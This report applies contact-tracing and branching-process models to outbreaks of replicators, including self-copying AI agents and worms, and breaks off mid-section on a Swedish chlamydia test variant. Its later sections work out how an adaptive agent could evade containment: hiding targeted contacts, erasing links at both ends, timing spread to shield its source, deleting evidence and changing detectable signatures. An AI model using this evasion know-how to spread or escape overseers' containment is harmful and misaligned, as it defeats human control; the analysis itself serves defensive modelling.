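# Contact tracing against agents that adapt: how evasion changes the odds of containing a self-copying outbreak

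## How does contact tracing end an outbreak?

Contact tracing is a public health method for stopping an infectious disease by following its path from person to person. Once a test or a doctor identifies an infected person, tracers ask who that person has met, find those contacts, and test or quarantine them before they infect anyone else. Health services have used it against gonorrhoea, SARS and Ebola, and on a very large scale against COVID-19. Mathematicians have modelled it since the 1980s, largely to estimate its chance of stopping an outbreak, given how fast the disease spreads and how many contacts the tracers reach.

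The same arithmetic works for any replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself which can copy themselves in turn, such as a virus, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help) or a self-copying AI agent. A case is then one infected person or one compromised machine. The arithmetic assumes that the replicator does not respond to being traced. An adaptive agent is a replicator, or the person steering it, that changes its behaviour in response to the measures taken against it, so it violates this assumption. How much this worsens the odds of containment depends on which quantity in the model the agent changes, so this report describes the model first.

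### When a chain of cases dies out

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody tries to contain the outbreak. At an R0 of 2.5, one case leads on average to 2.5 new cases in the first generation, 6.25 in the second, and about 9,500 in the tenth. The controlled reproduction number, Rc, is the same average with containment measures in force. If Rc is 0.75, a hundred cases lead on average to 75 new cases, then 56, then 42, and the outbreak eventually dies out.

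Averages leave out luck, which matters a great deal while there are only a few cases. A branching process puts it back in. Each case independently produces a random number of new cases, each of those does the same, and so on down the generations. Write p0 for the probability that a case infects nobody, p1 for the probability that it infects exactly one other, and so on. The extinction probability, q, is the chance that an outbreak started by a single case dies out. If that case infects three others, the outbreak dies out only if all three of the new chains do, which has probability q × q × q. Averaging over every possible number of new cases:

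q = p0 + p1q + p2q² + p3q³ + … = G(q)

The sum on the right, G, is the generating function of the number of new cases per case. The value 1 always solves this equation because the probabilities add up to 1, but it is often not the right value of q. The chance that the chain ends within one generation is G(0), within two generations G(G(0)), and within three G(G(G(0))). These probabilities increase toward the smallest non-negative solution, so that solution is q. When the average number of new cases per case is 1 or less, the smallest solution is 1 and extinction is certain. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* states that the process has a positive chance of surviving forever if and only if R0 is above 1, excluding the case in which everyone infects exactly one person.

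The equation for q is easy to solve if a case, after each infection it causes, has the same fixed chance of causing another before it recovers. The number of new cases it causes is then geometric, with G(s) = 1/(1 + R0(1 − s)), and the equation rearranges to (q − 1)(R0q − 1) = 0. So q is 1/R0 whenever R0 is above 1. At an R0 of 2.5, q is 0.4, so two in five introductions die out without any control.

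An outbreak is less likely to die out if there are several introductions, because each one starts its own chain and every chain has to end. If each chain dies out with probability q, n separate introductions all die out with probability qⁿ. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the standard form, in which the chance of a major epidemic is 1 − (1/R0)ⁿ. With q at 0.4, two introductions both die out 16% of the time, and five all die out 1% of the time. The rule assumes that the chains are independent, which is reasonable while nearly everyone is still uninfected. It also assumes that dying out and taking off are distinct outcomes, which is mostly true. Thompson and co-authors computed an example with 1,000 people, an R0 of 2 and one initial case, in which virtually every outbreak infected either at most 20 people or between 700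 and 860.

Two diseases with the same R0 can still have very different extinction probabilities, because R0 leaves out how evenly the cases share the spreading. Modellers usually describe the unevenness with a negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter k: the smaller k is, the more the infections come from a few cases. The geometric distribution is the special case k = 1, as *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) points out, and the Poisson distribution, in which differences between cases are pure chance, is the limit of very large k. Neither the Poisson nor the general negative binomial has a neat formula for q, but a computer finds it in an instant. For an R0 of 2.5:

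| Spread among cases | Cases that infect nobody | q from one case | Chance that five introductions all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (Poisson) | 8% | 0.11 | about 1 in 70,000 |
| Geometric (k = 1) | 29% | 0.40 | 1% |
| Very uneven (k = 0.16) | 64% | 0.79 | 32% |

The bottom row uses the value for the 2003 SARS outbreak from *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005). COVID-19 may have spread even more unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put its k at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread. Unevenness raises q because, when an average of 2.5 comes from a few large clusters and many cases that infect no one, a young chain has many chances to die out. Chains that survive have usually had a large cluster early,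 which makes them hard to catch.

### What isolation and tracing change

A case spreads the infection over time, and isolating it prevents only the spread that remains, so the benefit depends almost entirely on when isolation happens. Without tracing, the case first has to show signs, then someone has to notice them, test and act. With tracing, health workers already have the person's name and can act at the first sign or sooner, although any spread before signs appear reduces this advantage. Müller and Kretzschmar (2020), in *Contact Tracing*, a review of the models, describe tracing as a kind of second infection that follows the paths of the first and removes the people it reaches. Tracing starts later than the infection, so it has to catch up.

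A small example is enough to carry most of the argument. Let R0 be 2.5. Suppose that a traced case passes on only a share a = 0.2 of the infections it would normally cause, and that an untraced case, which ends up in isolation anyway but later, passes on b = 0.7. Tracing coverage, c, is the share of newly infected contacts that tracers reach. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any disease.) A fraction c of new cases then cause aR0 infections each, and the remaining 1 − c cause bR0, so the average is

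Rc = R0[ca + (1 − c)b]

At a coverage of 0.8, Rc is 2.5 × (0.16 + 0.14) = 0.75, and the outbreak ends. At 0.6, Rc is 2.5 × (0.12 + 0.28) = 1, which is the threshold. With no tracing, Rc is 1.75, so isolating people as they fall ill slows the outbreak but does not stop it. Even perfect tracing lowers Rc only to 0.5. In general, the threshold coverage is (b − 1/R0)/(b − a).

The chance of containing an outbreak changes gradually as Rc crosses 1. Below 1, a chain has on average 1/(1 − Rc) cases in total, counting the first and treating it like the rest. This gives four cases at a coverage of 0.8 and eight at 0.7. At a coverage of 0.5, Rc is 1.125. If the number of new cases per case is still geometric, the probability q that a single introduction dies out is then 1/1.125, or 0.89. The probability that twenty introductions all die out is only about 9%.

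Tracers can raise c by tracing in two directions. Forward tracing starts from a known case and looks for the people whom that case may have infected. Backward tracing looks for the person or event that infected the known case, then traces forward to everyone else whom that source infected. Backward tracing is attractive because it tends to find the sources that infected many people. Someone who infected ten others can be found through any of the ten, so sources turn up in proportion to the number of people they infected.

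Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, calculated how much is gained by tracing backward to the source of a known case. With negative binomial spread, that source has infected 1 + R0(1 + 1/k) people on average, including the known case. At an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.2, this is 16 people, compared with 2.5 for a randomly chosen case. Forward tracing from the known case alone can find at most 2.5 people on average, however uneven the spread. Over the values they thought plausible for COVID-19, adding backward tracing increased the share of later cases averted by a factor of two to three. They assumed that tracers reach the next generation before it becomes infectious, which is harder with backward tracing because there is an extra generation to work through.

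Estimates of this advantage have been too high before. Kojaku and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks*, argued statistically for the sampling effect and supported it with simulations in which each isolation prevented about 20 infections. Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accept the sampling result but not the simulations, which ran an epidemic to its end and then deleted everyone downstream of a traced case. Many of those people would have caught the disease from somebody else. When Juul and Strogatz simulated tracing while the disease was spreading, each isolation prevented one or two infections. Backward tracing did better when cases were equally infectious throughout, and forward tracing when infectiousness peaked around the onset of symptoms, as in COVID-19. In one comparison, isolating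 known cases without tracing prevented slightly more infections per isolated person (1.72) than tracing did (1.54).

It is still unclear whether uneven spread helps tracers overall, and Müller and Kretzschmar list the question as unsettled. Uneven spread gives backward tracing superspreaders to find, but *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model* (2020) reports that neither forward nor backward tracing alone copes adequately with superspreading events, and that in extreme cases backward tracing alone achieves nothing. In the formula above, tracing in either direction raises c.

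### The odds as they looked in February 2020

The best-known use of this method came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were about 24,550 confirmed cases worldwide, fewer than 200 of them outside China. In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) asked whether isolation and contact tracing alone could stop an outbreak that began with imported cases.

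Their model is a branching process. For each simulated case, it drew a number of potential infections from a negative binomial distribution with the SARS value of k, 0.16, and gave each potential infection a date. Isolation worked perfectly, so an infection did not happen if the infecting case was already isolated on that date. Tracers reached each new case with a set probability. A traced case was isolated as soon as symptoms appeared, and a missed case was isolated after a further delay. Contacts without symptoms were not quarantined, so tracing could not prevent spread before symptoms.

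Hellewell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of the following:

- an R0 of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5;
- five, 20 or 40 initial cases;
- coverage from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points;
- a short delay from symptoms to isolation (3.8 days on average, from the end of the SARS outbreak in Singapore) or a long one (9.1 days, from the first weeks in Wuhan);
- different shares of spread before symptoms, with 15% as the standard value;
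- either no subclinical cases or 10%, a subclinical case being one that shows no symptoms, never goes into isolation and reveals no contacts.

An outbreak counted as controlled if it produced no new infections between weeks 12 and 16. Any outbreak that reached 5,000 cases counted as uncontrolled.

In the simulations, tracers could control most outbreaks at an R0 of 1.5 while reaching fewer than half of contacts. They needed to reach more than 70% at an R0 of 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5. The simple formula gives lower thresholds of 7%, 60% and 83% for the same three values, partly because it requires only that the outbreak end eventually, whereas the simulated outbreaks began with several cases and had to end within twelve weeks.

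In the paper's standard scenario (an R0 of 2.5, 20 initial cases, the short delay, no subclinical cases), tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks. With everything else unchanged, the long delay cut that figure to 31%, and making one case in ten subclinical cut it to 37%. The subclinical result is perhaps the most important in the paper for understanding a replicator that hides.

The number of initial cases also had a large effect, as expected from the qⁿ rule. More than 40% of outbreaks that began with five cases ended without any contact tracing. The table above gives 32% for five introductions at this k with no control measures, so luck accounts for much of that result and isolation for the rest. With 40 initial cases, tracing 80% of contacts was no longer enough to control 80% of outbreaks.

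The model had no limit on how many people the tracers could handle. Many of the controlled outbreaks had between 25 and 100 new symptomatic cases in their worst week. At 20 contacts per case, tracers would have to find 2,000 people for 100 cases.

Readers drew different lessons from the paper, which gives two different conclusions. Its summary concludes that highly effective tracing and isolation is enough in most scenarios, while its discussion concludes that tracing and isolation alone are insufficient in most plausible scenarios. Both fit the simulations. They differ on whether a health service can plausibly be expected to reach 80% of contacts and isolate cases within about four days.

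### What health services managed

Mostly it was not. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control*, studied the Chinese city of Shenzhen in early 2022, where they had records of 1,187 cases and 86,451 close contacts. Tracers there missed 18.6% of infections and had a target time of 11 hours. For comparison the same paper cites miss rates of 39% in the United Kingdom, 66% in the United States and 73% in Hong Kong. From simulations built on the Shenzhen contact data, Wang and colleagues worked out the highest R0 that tracing could contain without mass testing or strict distancing:

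| Time to trace contacts | 18.6% missed | 40% missed | 60% missed | 70% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 3.10 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 24 hours | 2.39 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 48 hours | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 72 hours | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

An R0 of 2.5 falls within the limit in one of the sixteen cells. Strict distancing cut the average number of contacts from 178 to 51 and raised that cell's limit from 3.10 to 12.88, so much of what tracing seems to achieve in practice may be due to the measures used alongside it. Wang and colleagues call their thresholds optimistic because they leave out imported cases.

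The simple formula gives a limit of 3.4 with 18.6% missed and 1.8 with 70% missed. Its limits are close to the table's when coverage is high but too high when coverage is low, because it applies a 30% cut in spread even to untraced cases.

Other countries' records are more discouraging. Bayly, Stoddard and colleagues (2023), in *Looking under the lamp-post*, estimated that tracing in the United States before the Omicron variant is unlikely to have identified more than 1.65% of transmission events. This is also a model result, and it is a stricter measure than the share of contacts reached, because every step from test to interview to reply has to succeed. In Belgium, according to *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium*, 19.1% of confirmed cases in Flanders and Brussels between September 2020 and December 2021 were people whom tracers had already listed as contacts.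 They caused an average of 0.23 known infections each, compared with 0.28 for other cases, a reduction of 18%. The example above assumes a reduction of about 70%. With the Belgian coverage and reduction in the formula, Rc falls only from 1.75 to 1.69. The comparison is rough because the infection counts come from what people told tracers and surely miss many infections, but with coverage of 19%, the error would have to be large for tracing to have lowered Rc by much.

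Direct evidence that contact tracing reduced spread is weak. The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* found 14 observational studies that consistently linked tracing with better control, but rated the certainty of that evidence very low. It rated the evidence from 18 modelling studies as high certainty, but only if tracing is prompt and thorough, with isolation within two or three days of symptoms and quarantine for at least 80% of contacts. Another review, *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*, includes a study of 313 Chinese cities in which stricter tracing was associated with fewer new cases, though cities with strict tracing also tend to apply other measures strictly, which may explain some of the difference.

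A delay in tracing a batch of cases in England in September 2020 came closer to an experiment. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* reports no significant harm to health from the delay. It gives several explanations, including that tracing was slow for everyone at the time, that many people had warned their contacts themselves, and that most contacts lived in the same household, where isolation does little.

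Backward tracing has a similar record. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (Boelsums and colleagues) reports a trial around Rotterdam in early 2021, which found that it added nothing to ordinary tracing. *Letter to the editor* (Fraser, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) objects that the trial took place during an almost total lockdown, when there were few of the bar and restaurant clusters that backward tracing is meant to find. The objection seems fair, so it remains unclear whether backward tracing helps.

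None of this refutes the models, because most places traced slowly and with low coverage, and the models predict that such tracing will fail against an R0 of 2.5.

### What the models hold fixed

People forgot whom they had met, phones went unanswered, laboratories fell behind. The virus brought about none of these failures in response to the tracers, and the models have no place for a replicator that would. They hold four things fixed:

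- Contacts can be discovered. Coverage depends on the tracers' effort and on people's memory and cooperation, and the contacts they miss are a matter of chance.
- Cases can be recognised. In the model of Hellewell and colleagues every case with symptoms eventually comes to light, and the signs that identify a case in the first week still identify one in the twelfth.
- Timing does not depend on the response. The interval between infection and symptoms, and the point at which a case is most infectious, have the same distribution whether or not anyone is tracing.
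- Spread does not seek out weak coverage. Each new case has the same probability c of being found, wherever it arises. Müller and Kretzschmar already saw trouble here with tracing by phone app, since people without the app tend to know one another and can form a reservoir of infection, and that happens without anything aiming for it.

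## What happens when the agent hides its contacts?

In the baseline example, tracers reached 80% of new infections and missed the rest at random. An agent that hides whom it has infected deliberately lowers that percentage. How much this weakens containment depends mostly on whether defenders eventually find the hidden infections some other way. The agent has to hide a quarter of its contacts to escape control if they do, but only about 6% if they don't.

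### Hidden contacts

Suppose the agent erases the link between a case and some of the cases it causes, but those new cases still show signs in due course. Someone notices them, isolates them late and traces their contacts as usual. If the agent hides a share u of its contacts, picked at random, coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − u). With the baseline values (an R0 of 2.5, traced cases passing on 20% of their usual infections and untraced cases 70%), the formula for Rc shrinks to

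Rc = 0.75 + u

Hiding 25% of contacts therefore raises Rc to 1, and hiding half raises it to 1.25. Hiding all of them raises it to 1.75, which is the value for isolation with no tracing and the highest Rc an agent can reach by hiding contacts alone.

An Rc of 1.25 doesn't guarantee escape. Start with an untraced case, since nobody is looking for the first one. Write qT and qU for the chances that the chains started by a traced and an untraced case die out, and x for the chance that the chain started by a new case of unknown type survives. With half the contacts hidden, tracers reach 40% of new cases and miss 60%. If the number of new cases per case is geometric, as before,

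qT = 1/(1 + 0.5x), qU = 1/(1 + 1.75x), x = 1 − 0.4qT − 0.6qU

The solution is x ≈ 0.16 and qU ≈ 0.78. The probability that five untraced cases all die out is about 0.28. Without hiding, both probabilities were 1.

### Hidden cases

A hidden case is one that nobody ever finds. It stays out of isolation for good and reveals no contacts. Suppose that a share h of new infections become hidden cases, whoever caused them. The model then needs three types of case, and a next-generation matrix to keep track of them. Each column gives the average number of new cases of each type that one case causes:

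| New cases | From a traced case | From an untraced case | From a hidden case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced | 0.4(1 − h) | 1.4(1 − h) | 0 |
| Untraced | 0.1(1 − h) | 0.35(1 − h) | 2.5(1 − h) |
| Hidden | 0.5h | 1.75h | 2.5h |

The columns add up to 0.5, 1.75 and 2.5, the total number of infections that each type of case causes. The zero at the top right is there because tracers have nobody to ask about the contacts of a hidden case. Multiplying the current numbers of cases by the matrix gives the next generation. After a few generations the mix of types settles down, and from then on the total changes by the same factor each time. That factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is Rc. For this matrix it is the positive solution of

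Rc² − (0.75 + 1.75h)Rc − 2.5h(1 − h) = 0

Setting Rc to 1 leaves 0.25 − 4.25h + 2.5h² = 0, so the threshold is an h of about 6.1%.

| Share hidden | Rc, hidden contacts | Rc, hidden cases | Five untraced cases all die out, hidden contacts | Five untraced cases all die out, hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | certain | certain |
| 6% | 0.81 | 1.00 | certain | certain |
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.13 | certain | 64% |
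| 25% | 1.00 | 1.50 | certain | 22% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 28% | 8% |

A hidden case leads to many more infections than a hidden contact does. Adding one case of each type to the example without hiding shows why. An average new case there starts a chain of 4 cases, counting itself. A traced case causes 0.5 infections, each starting an average chain, so its chain has 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 cases. An untraced case causes 1.75 infections, so its chain has 1 + 1.75 × 4 = 8 cases. A hidden case causes 2.5 infections, all untraced, so its chain has 1 + 2.5 × 8 = 21 cases.

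Hiding a contact adds 4 cases to the average chain of 4, and hiding a case adds 17. The ratio of these two increases is roughly the ratio of the two thresholds. Of the 17 extra cases, only 7 come from failing to isolate the hidden case. The other 10 come from losing its list of contacts, because all of its infections then get a head start on the tracers.

This comparison slightly overstates the effect of hiding a case, because each hidden case has several links to lose. At the threshold, 6% of cases are hidden, but about 20% of all links between cases have a hidden case at one end. The difference is much smaller when measured in links, at 20% against 25%.

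The subclinical cases in the simulations of Hellewell and colleagues were hidden in this sense, which is why even a small number of them made outbreaks much harder to contain.

Defenders can partly see this happening, because the infections caused by a hidden case turn up with no known source. *Modeling Contact Tracing in Outbreaks with Application to Ebola* (2015) shows that if health workers find every case, the share of cases whom tracers had already listed as contacts equals the tracing coverage. (The Belgian figure of 19.1% is a count of this kind.) The two are no longer equal when some cases are hidden, because nobody counts those cases. With a quarter of new infections hidden, tracers in the example would find 47% of the known cases on their lists. Putting 0.47 into the baseline formula, they would calculate an Rc of 1.17, when the true value is 1.5. They would know that the outbreak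 was growing but underestimate its growth.

### Tracing on a tree of infections

The matrix is a crude model of tracing because it includes only one step forward from a known case. Real tracers can follow a chain from case to case and in both directions, which gives them a second chance to find anyone they missed.

*A branching process with contact tracing* (Barlow, 2022) models an outbreak and works out exactly when tracing ends it. Each case has probability p of being detected from its own signs, a fixed number b of generations after infection. Each link between a case and its infector is traceable with probability α, independently of the other links. As soon as a case is detected, tracers follow every traceable link from it, forward and backward, and do the same from each case they reach. They immediately remove every case they find.

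Removing the untraceable links splits the tree of infections into clusters, and a single detection removes a whole cluster. The outbreak can survive only by starting new clusters through untraceable links. Barlow calls the first case in a new cluster a cluster seed. Clusters develop independently, so the seeds form their own branching process. The outbreak is certain to end if and only if each cluster produces, on average, no more than one new seed.

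If every case eventually comes to light (p = 1), the condition is

R0(1 − α)[1 + αR0 + (αR0)² + … + (αR0)^(b−1)] ≤ 1

The sum in square brackets counts the cluster's members, generation by generation, until the first detection reaches them, and the factor in front is the number of new seeds each member produces. At an R0 of 2.5, containing the outbreak requires 60% of links to be traceable if detection takes one generation, 87% if it takes two and 96% if it takes three. When delays are long, each further generation divides the share of links that tracers can lose by roughly R0, so an agent facing slow defenders needs to hide hardly any of its contacts.

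Barlow's condition also separates the two features of a hidden case, which shows no signs and leaves no links. With the delay still at one generation and a Poisson number of new cases, the share of links that must be traceable rises from 60% to 66% if 10% of cases never show signs, and to 84% if half never do. Tracers can cope with that many silent cases because they can still reach them through the people who infected them or the people they infected. In the matrix, with 80% coverage, hiding 6% of cases was enough to end control because those cases had no links at all. The two models differ in other ways, and Barlow's tracers are implausibly good because they work instantly and always know whether a person they trace is infected. But the comparison suggests that an agent gains much less from showing no signs than from showing no signs and also leaving no links.

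*Exact and approximate formulas for contact tracing on random trees* (2019) gives an approximation for the opposite situation, in which tracers rarely succeed. Let R be the reproduction number with isolation but without tracing, p the probability of tracing any one contact, and s the share of cases that come to light through their own signs. In a large, well-mixed population the formula reduces to

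Rc ≈ R[1 − (ps/2)(R + 1)]

The last bracket includes R because tracers can reach a case through any of the people it infected, and 1 because they can also reach it through the one who infected it. Since p and s appear only as a product, hiding half of the contacts weakens tracing by the same factor as suppressing the signs of half the cases. Suppressing signs also raises R, so it still helps the agent more. The approximation is only good for small p.

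Müller and Hösel (2020), in *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model*, found that super-spreading events make tracing more effective if few cases show symptoms, if the tracing probability is high, or if people become infectious well after they would fall ill. Otherwise, such events can make it less effective. Tracers catch super-spreaders quickly, but there are too few of them for this to shorten the infectious time of the average case. Tracing helps more by diagnosing other people infected at the same event. With values suited to COVID-19, super-spreading had a modest effect on tracing in either direction.

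All of these results assume that contacts are found or missed at random. Barlow's clusters are independent only because whether one link is traceable doesn't affect whether any other is, and the other two models also give every contact the same independent probability of being found. An agent that chooses which contacts to hide can disrupt tracing far more than if the same number were missed at random.

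Suppose 10% of cases cause 80% of the spread, as in one estimate for COVID-19. At an R0 of 2.5, each case in that 10% causes 20 infections when nobody intervenes. An agent that hides contacts at random still needs to hide 25% of them to bring Rc to 1. If it hides only the contacts who will each cause 20 infections, it needs to hide about 3% of all contacts. A virus cannot identify these contacts, and people seldom know in advance which of their acquaintances will infect many others, but software may well be able to tell which machines have the most connections.

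One of Barlow's results still holds when agents hide their contacts, because it doesn't involve links. If defenders recognise cases through their own signs, without delay and often enough that R0(1 − p) is at most 1, the outbreak ends without any tracing, so an agent gains nothing by hiding its contacts.

### When people conceal their contacts

In human outbreaks, the host hides contacts and the pathogen plays no part. An infected person may keep quiet about an affair, an illegal party or a colleague who can't afford two weeks without pay. The usual figures make it hard to tell how common this is. The miss rates that Wang and colleagues collected for COVID-19, from 18.6% in Shenzhen to 73% in Hong Kong, combine the contacts people concealed, the ones they forgot and the strangers they never knew about. These rates set an upper limit, since concealment can't account for more infections than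 tracers missed in total. In Shenzhen that limit is below the 25% in the example. In the other places it is well above 25%, so concealment could have been decisive or hardly mattered there.

When a person conceals a meeting, tracers can still learn about it from the other person who was there. If both people independently conceal half of their contacts, only a quarter of meetings go entirely unreported. But when the source conceals a meeting, tracers can ask the newly infected person about it only after finding them some other way, and by then that person may have infected others. The answer still leads tracers back to the source, and from there to everyone else the source infected.

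Tracers can also ask about gatherings instead of names, then look for everyone infected at the same gathering as a known case. *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups* (Zhang and Favero, 2025) models this approach. When one of those infected falls ill and is diagnosed, tracers identify the gathering and reach each of the others with probability p. A person infected alongside four others has four chances of being found, even if they say nothing themselves. The method finds no one if every infection happens between two people alone. It also assumes that tracers always learn of the gathering, so it fails if the guests agree to deny that it took place.

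A self-copying program can hide its contacts more effectively than any of these people. Once it spreads from one machine to another, copies of it run on both and can erase both records of the contact. If each end independently concealed half its contacts, tracers would lose a quarter of the links, but they can lose half when both ends conceal the same ones. Someone else holds any remaining evidence, usually whoever runs the network between the two machines.

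### Finding the source from other people's records

Finding the source of an outbreak doesn't change Rc, but it can let defenders stop the source from starting new chains. This matters whenever each chain has a fair chance of dying out. In the example with half the contacts hidden, the chance that every chain dies out is 28% after five introductions and only 8% after ten, so if defenders leave the source in place, it will eventually start a chain that survives.

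Network records can reveal the source of a computer worm even if no infected machine reports its contacts. Xie (2005), in *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security*, starts from the observation that an attack cannot progress unless the attacker and the compromised machines communicate. Her records list which machine contacted which and when, and nearly all the entries are legitimate traffic. In her test data, about 800 connections that spread the infection were mixed in with 1.5 to 2 million others.

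*Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks*, by Xie, Sekar and colleagues, also describes her method, which picks a connection at random and steps backward in time, from each machine to an earlier connection that reached it. It repeats this walk thousands of times and counts how often each connection turns up. A worm spreads like a tree, from one root to a huge number of branches, so walks that begin far apart tend to converge near the root. The connections that turn up most often are therefore good candidates for the first infections. The method doesn't require knowing what the worm looks like, and it also works on many slow worms that hide among ordinary traffic.

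The evidence for this is decent but partly artificial, because Xie inserted the worm traffic into real records from a university network. The method also tolerates only small gaps in the records, and on the internet the gaps are large because each network operator holds only its own part. In *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, Xie, Sekar and colleagues proposed a way for operators to search jointly, with any two of them exchanging only records that both already have. This addresses privacy concerns, but operators must still keep the records and take part.

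Investigators can sometimes trace infections from a small fraction of the traffic. The Witty worm infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes in March 2004. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, investigated it with recordings from two blocks of unused internet addresses, each receiving only about 1/256 of the worm's traffic. The worm chose its targets with a simple random number generator, and a single recorded packet was enough to work out the generator's current state. From that state, they could recompute what an infected machine had sent, including packets that nobody had recorded. They used this to infer which machines had infected which others and to identify the machine from which the attacker had released the worm.

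Witty's author made no special effort to prevent any of this, so the worm is weak evidence about an agent that does. It does show that a replicator with predictable behaviour can leave a usable record of its contacts even if it keeps no log. This is also a reason not to read the 6% threshold too literally, since a case that looks hidden on the day may prove traceable once someone has analysed the records, although that may be too late for containment.

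### Outbreaks shaped to protect their source

Without records of who contacted whom, an investigator may know only which members of a network have become infected. In ordinary spread, this still reveals a lot about the source, which tends to be near the middle of the infected group. On an idealised network with no loops, where everyone has the same number of contacts (at least three), an investigator can identify the exact source with a probability that does not fall to zero however large the outbreak gets.

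Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2014), in *Spy vs. Spy*, showed that this is true of ordinary spread but not of all spread. To protect people who post anonymous messages under authoritarian governments, they designed a pattern of delays that keeps the author away from the middle of the group that receives the message. On the same idealised network, nearly everyone who has the message is equally likely to have written it, so with n recipients the investigator's chance of identifying the author is about 1/n. The message takes at most twice as long to reach a given number of people as it would at full speed.

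For a replicator that can control its own timing, a factor of two is not a large loss. But the guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the investigator sees the network only once and doesn't know when anyone received the message or from whom. The protection also weakens as the number of contacts varies more from person to person, though in simulations on a network of 9,502 Facebook users the source was still hard to find. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015) considers an investigator who has spies in the network. Against that investigator, the protection approaches perfection only as the number of contacts per person grows.

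A source that starts several outbreaks loses most of this protection. Rácz and Richey (2020), in *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions*, studied independent outbreaks from the same source. With one outbreak, an investigator's chance of identifying the source can fall exponentially as the outbreak spreads. With two, it falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. With three, it stays at or above (d − 1)(d − 2)/d² if everyone has d contacts, whatever delays the source uses within this family of methods. That minimum is 22% for three contacts each and 72% for ten. This is because each outbreak moves away from the source in a random direction, and if three go in different directions, the paths connecting them all meet only at the source.

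Rácz and Richey also found a drawback to hiding that the factor of two does not include. Under the perfectly concealing version, the fully infected area around the source has an average radius of at most one step. Hiding the source better means spreading less in its neighbourhood, which may be where an agent most wants to spread.

An agent can also tamper with the evidence after the spread, without changing the spread itself. Waniek, Holme and colleagues (2022), in *Social diffusion sources can escape detection*, simulated a source that either deletes some of its own links or adds false participants to mislead the investigator. Simple rules of thumb usually worked well enough, even though finding the best way to hide is computationally intractable in 11 of the 12 versions of the problem they analysed. Deleting one link generally hid the source as well as adding several false participants,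 and in networks with a few very well-connected members it could work as well as adding tens of them. Waniek and colleagues conclude that investigators should put their effort into exposing concealed links and worry less about planted ones.

In their simulations, the source became harder to find the longer the outbreak had run, and easier to find in very large, sparse networks. Hiding also worked better the less the investigator knew about the network. These results assume that the source can change what the investigator sees. Waniek and colleagues point out that on a platform that logs every interaction, deleting a link afterward fools outside observers but not the platform's administrators.

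## What happens when it changes the signs by which it is recognised?

Tracers who reach an infected contact still have to recognise it as a case. For a disease they use a test, and for a computer worm they use a scanner that looks for known code or traffic. Both detect a signature, a pattern that cases have and healthy people or machines lack. If a replicator's signature changes, tracers can follow every link and examine the right contact but fail to recognise the infection. The damage depends on whether a missed case passes the changed signature on to the cases it infects.

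### Misses that breed true

A test can miss cases for reasons unrelated to the replicator, such as a badly taken swab. If it misses each new case independently, the missed cases act like hidden ones, and in the baseline example control fails when about 6% of cases are hidden. Still, the people a missed case infects are as easy to recognise as anyone else, so defenders get another chance to detect the spread in each generation.

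If a case and all its descendants carry a change that the test can't detect, the test misses the whole lineage. Nobody isolates these cases or traces their contacts, so they spread at the full R0 of 2.5 while the recognisable cases die out at an Rc of 0.75. Even when a test detects 99.9% of cases, if the other 0.1% pass on the change that hides them, the outbreak's long-run growth is the same as with no response.

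With geometric spread, two in five such lineages die out by chance, so one missed case starts a lasting lineage with probability 0.6. With spread as uneven as in SARS, the probability would be about 0.21. Better tracing doesn't change this, except that tracers who isolate every contact without waiting for a test result might catch the first missed case through a recognised infector. Once that case has infected others, tracers can't reach them from any recognised case.

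Only a new signature brings the lineage back within reach, and the lineage grows while defenders work on one. It has on average about 6 new cases in its second generation, 39 in its fourth and 244 in its sixth. Those averages include the lineages that have already died out, so the survivors are larger:

| Generations until the update | Chance that the lineage is still spreading | Average current cases if it is | Average total by the end of the outbreak |
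|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 64% | 10 | 54 |
| 4 | 61% | 64 | 338 |
| 6 | 60% | 406 | 2,115 |

The last column covers all lineages, including those that die out early. It treats the cases current at the update as ordinary untraced cases from then on, each leading to seven more on average. It also assumes the tracers can handle any number of cases, which is optimistic in the bottom row. Each generation of delay multiplies the final total by about 2.5. Six generations may take years for a sexually transmitted infection and less than an hour for a fast worm. Work on the update can't begin until someone notices that the old signature has failed.

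### The chlamydia variant that Swedish tests missed

In 2006, Swedish laboratory researchers discovered a variant of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, the bacterium that causes chlamydia, that two widely used tests could not detect. It had lost 377 letters of DNA that contained the only targets of both tests. A third test, made by Becton Dickinson, targeted a different sequence and still worked. Because counties had bought different tests, this was close to a natural experiment.

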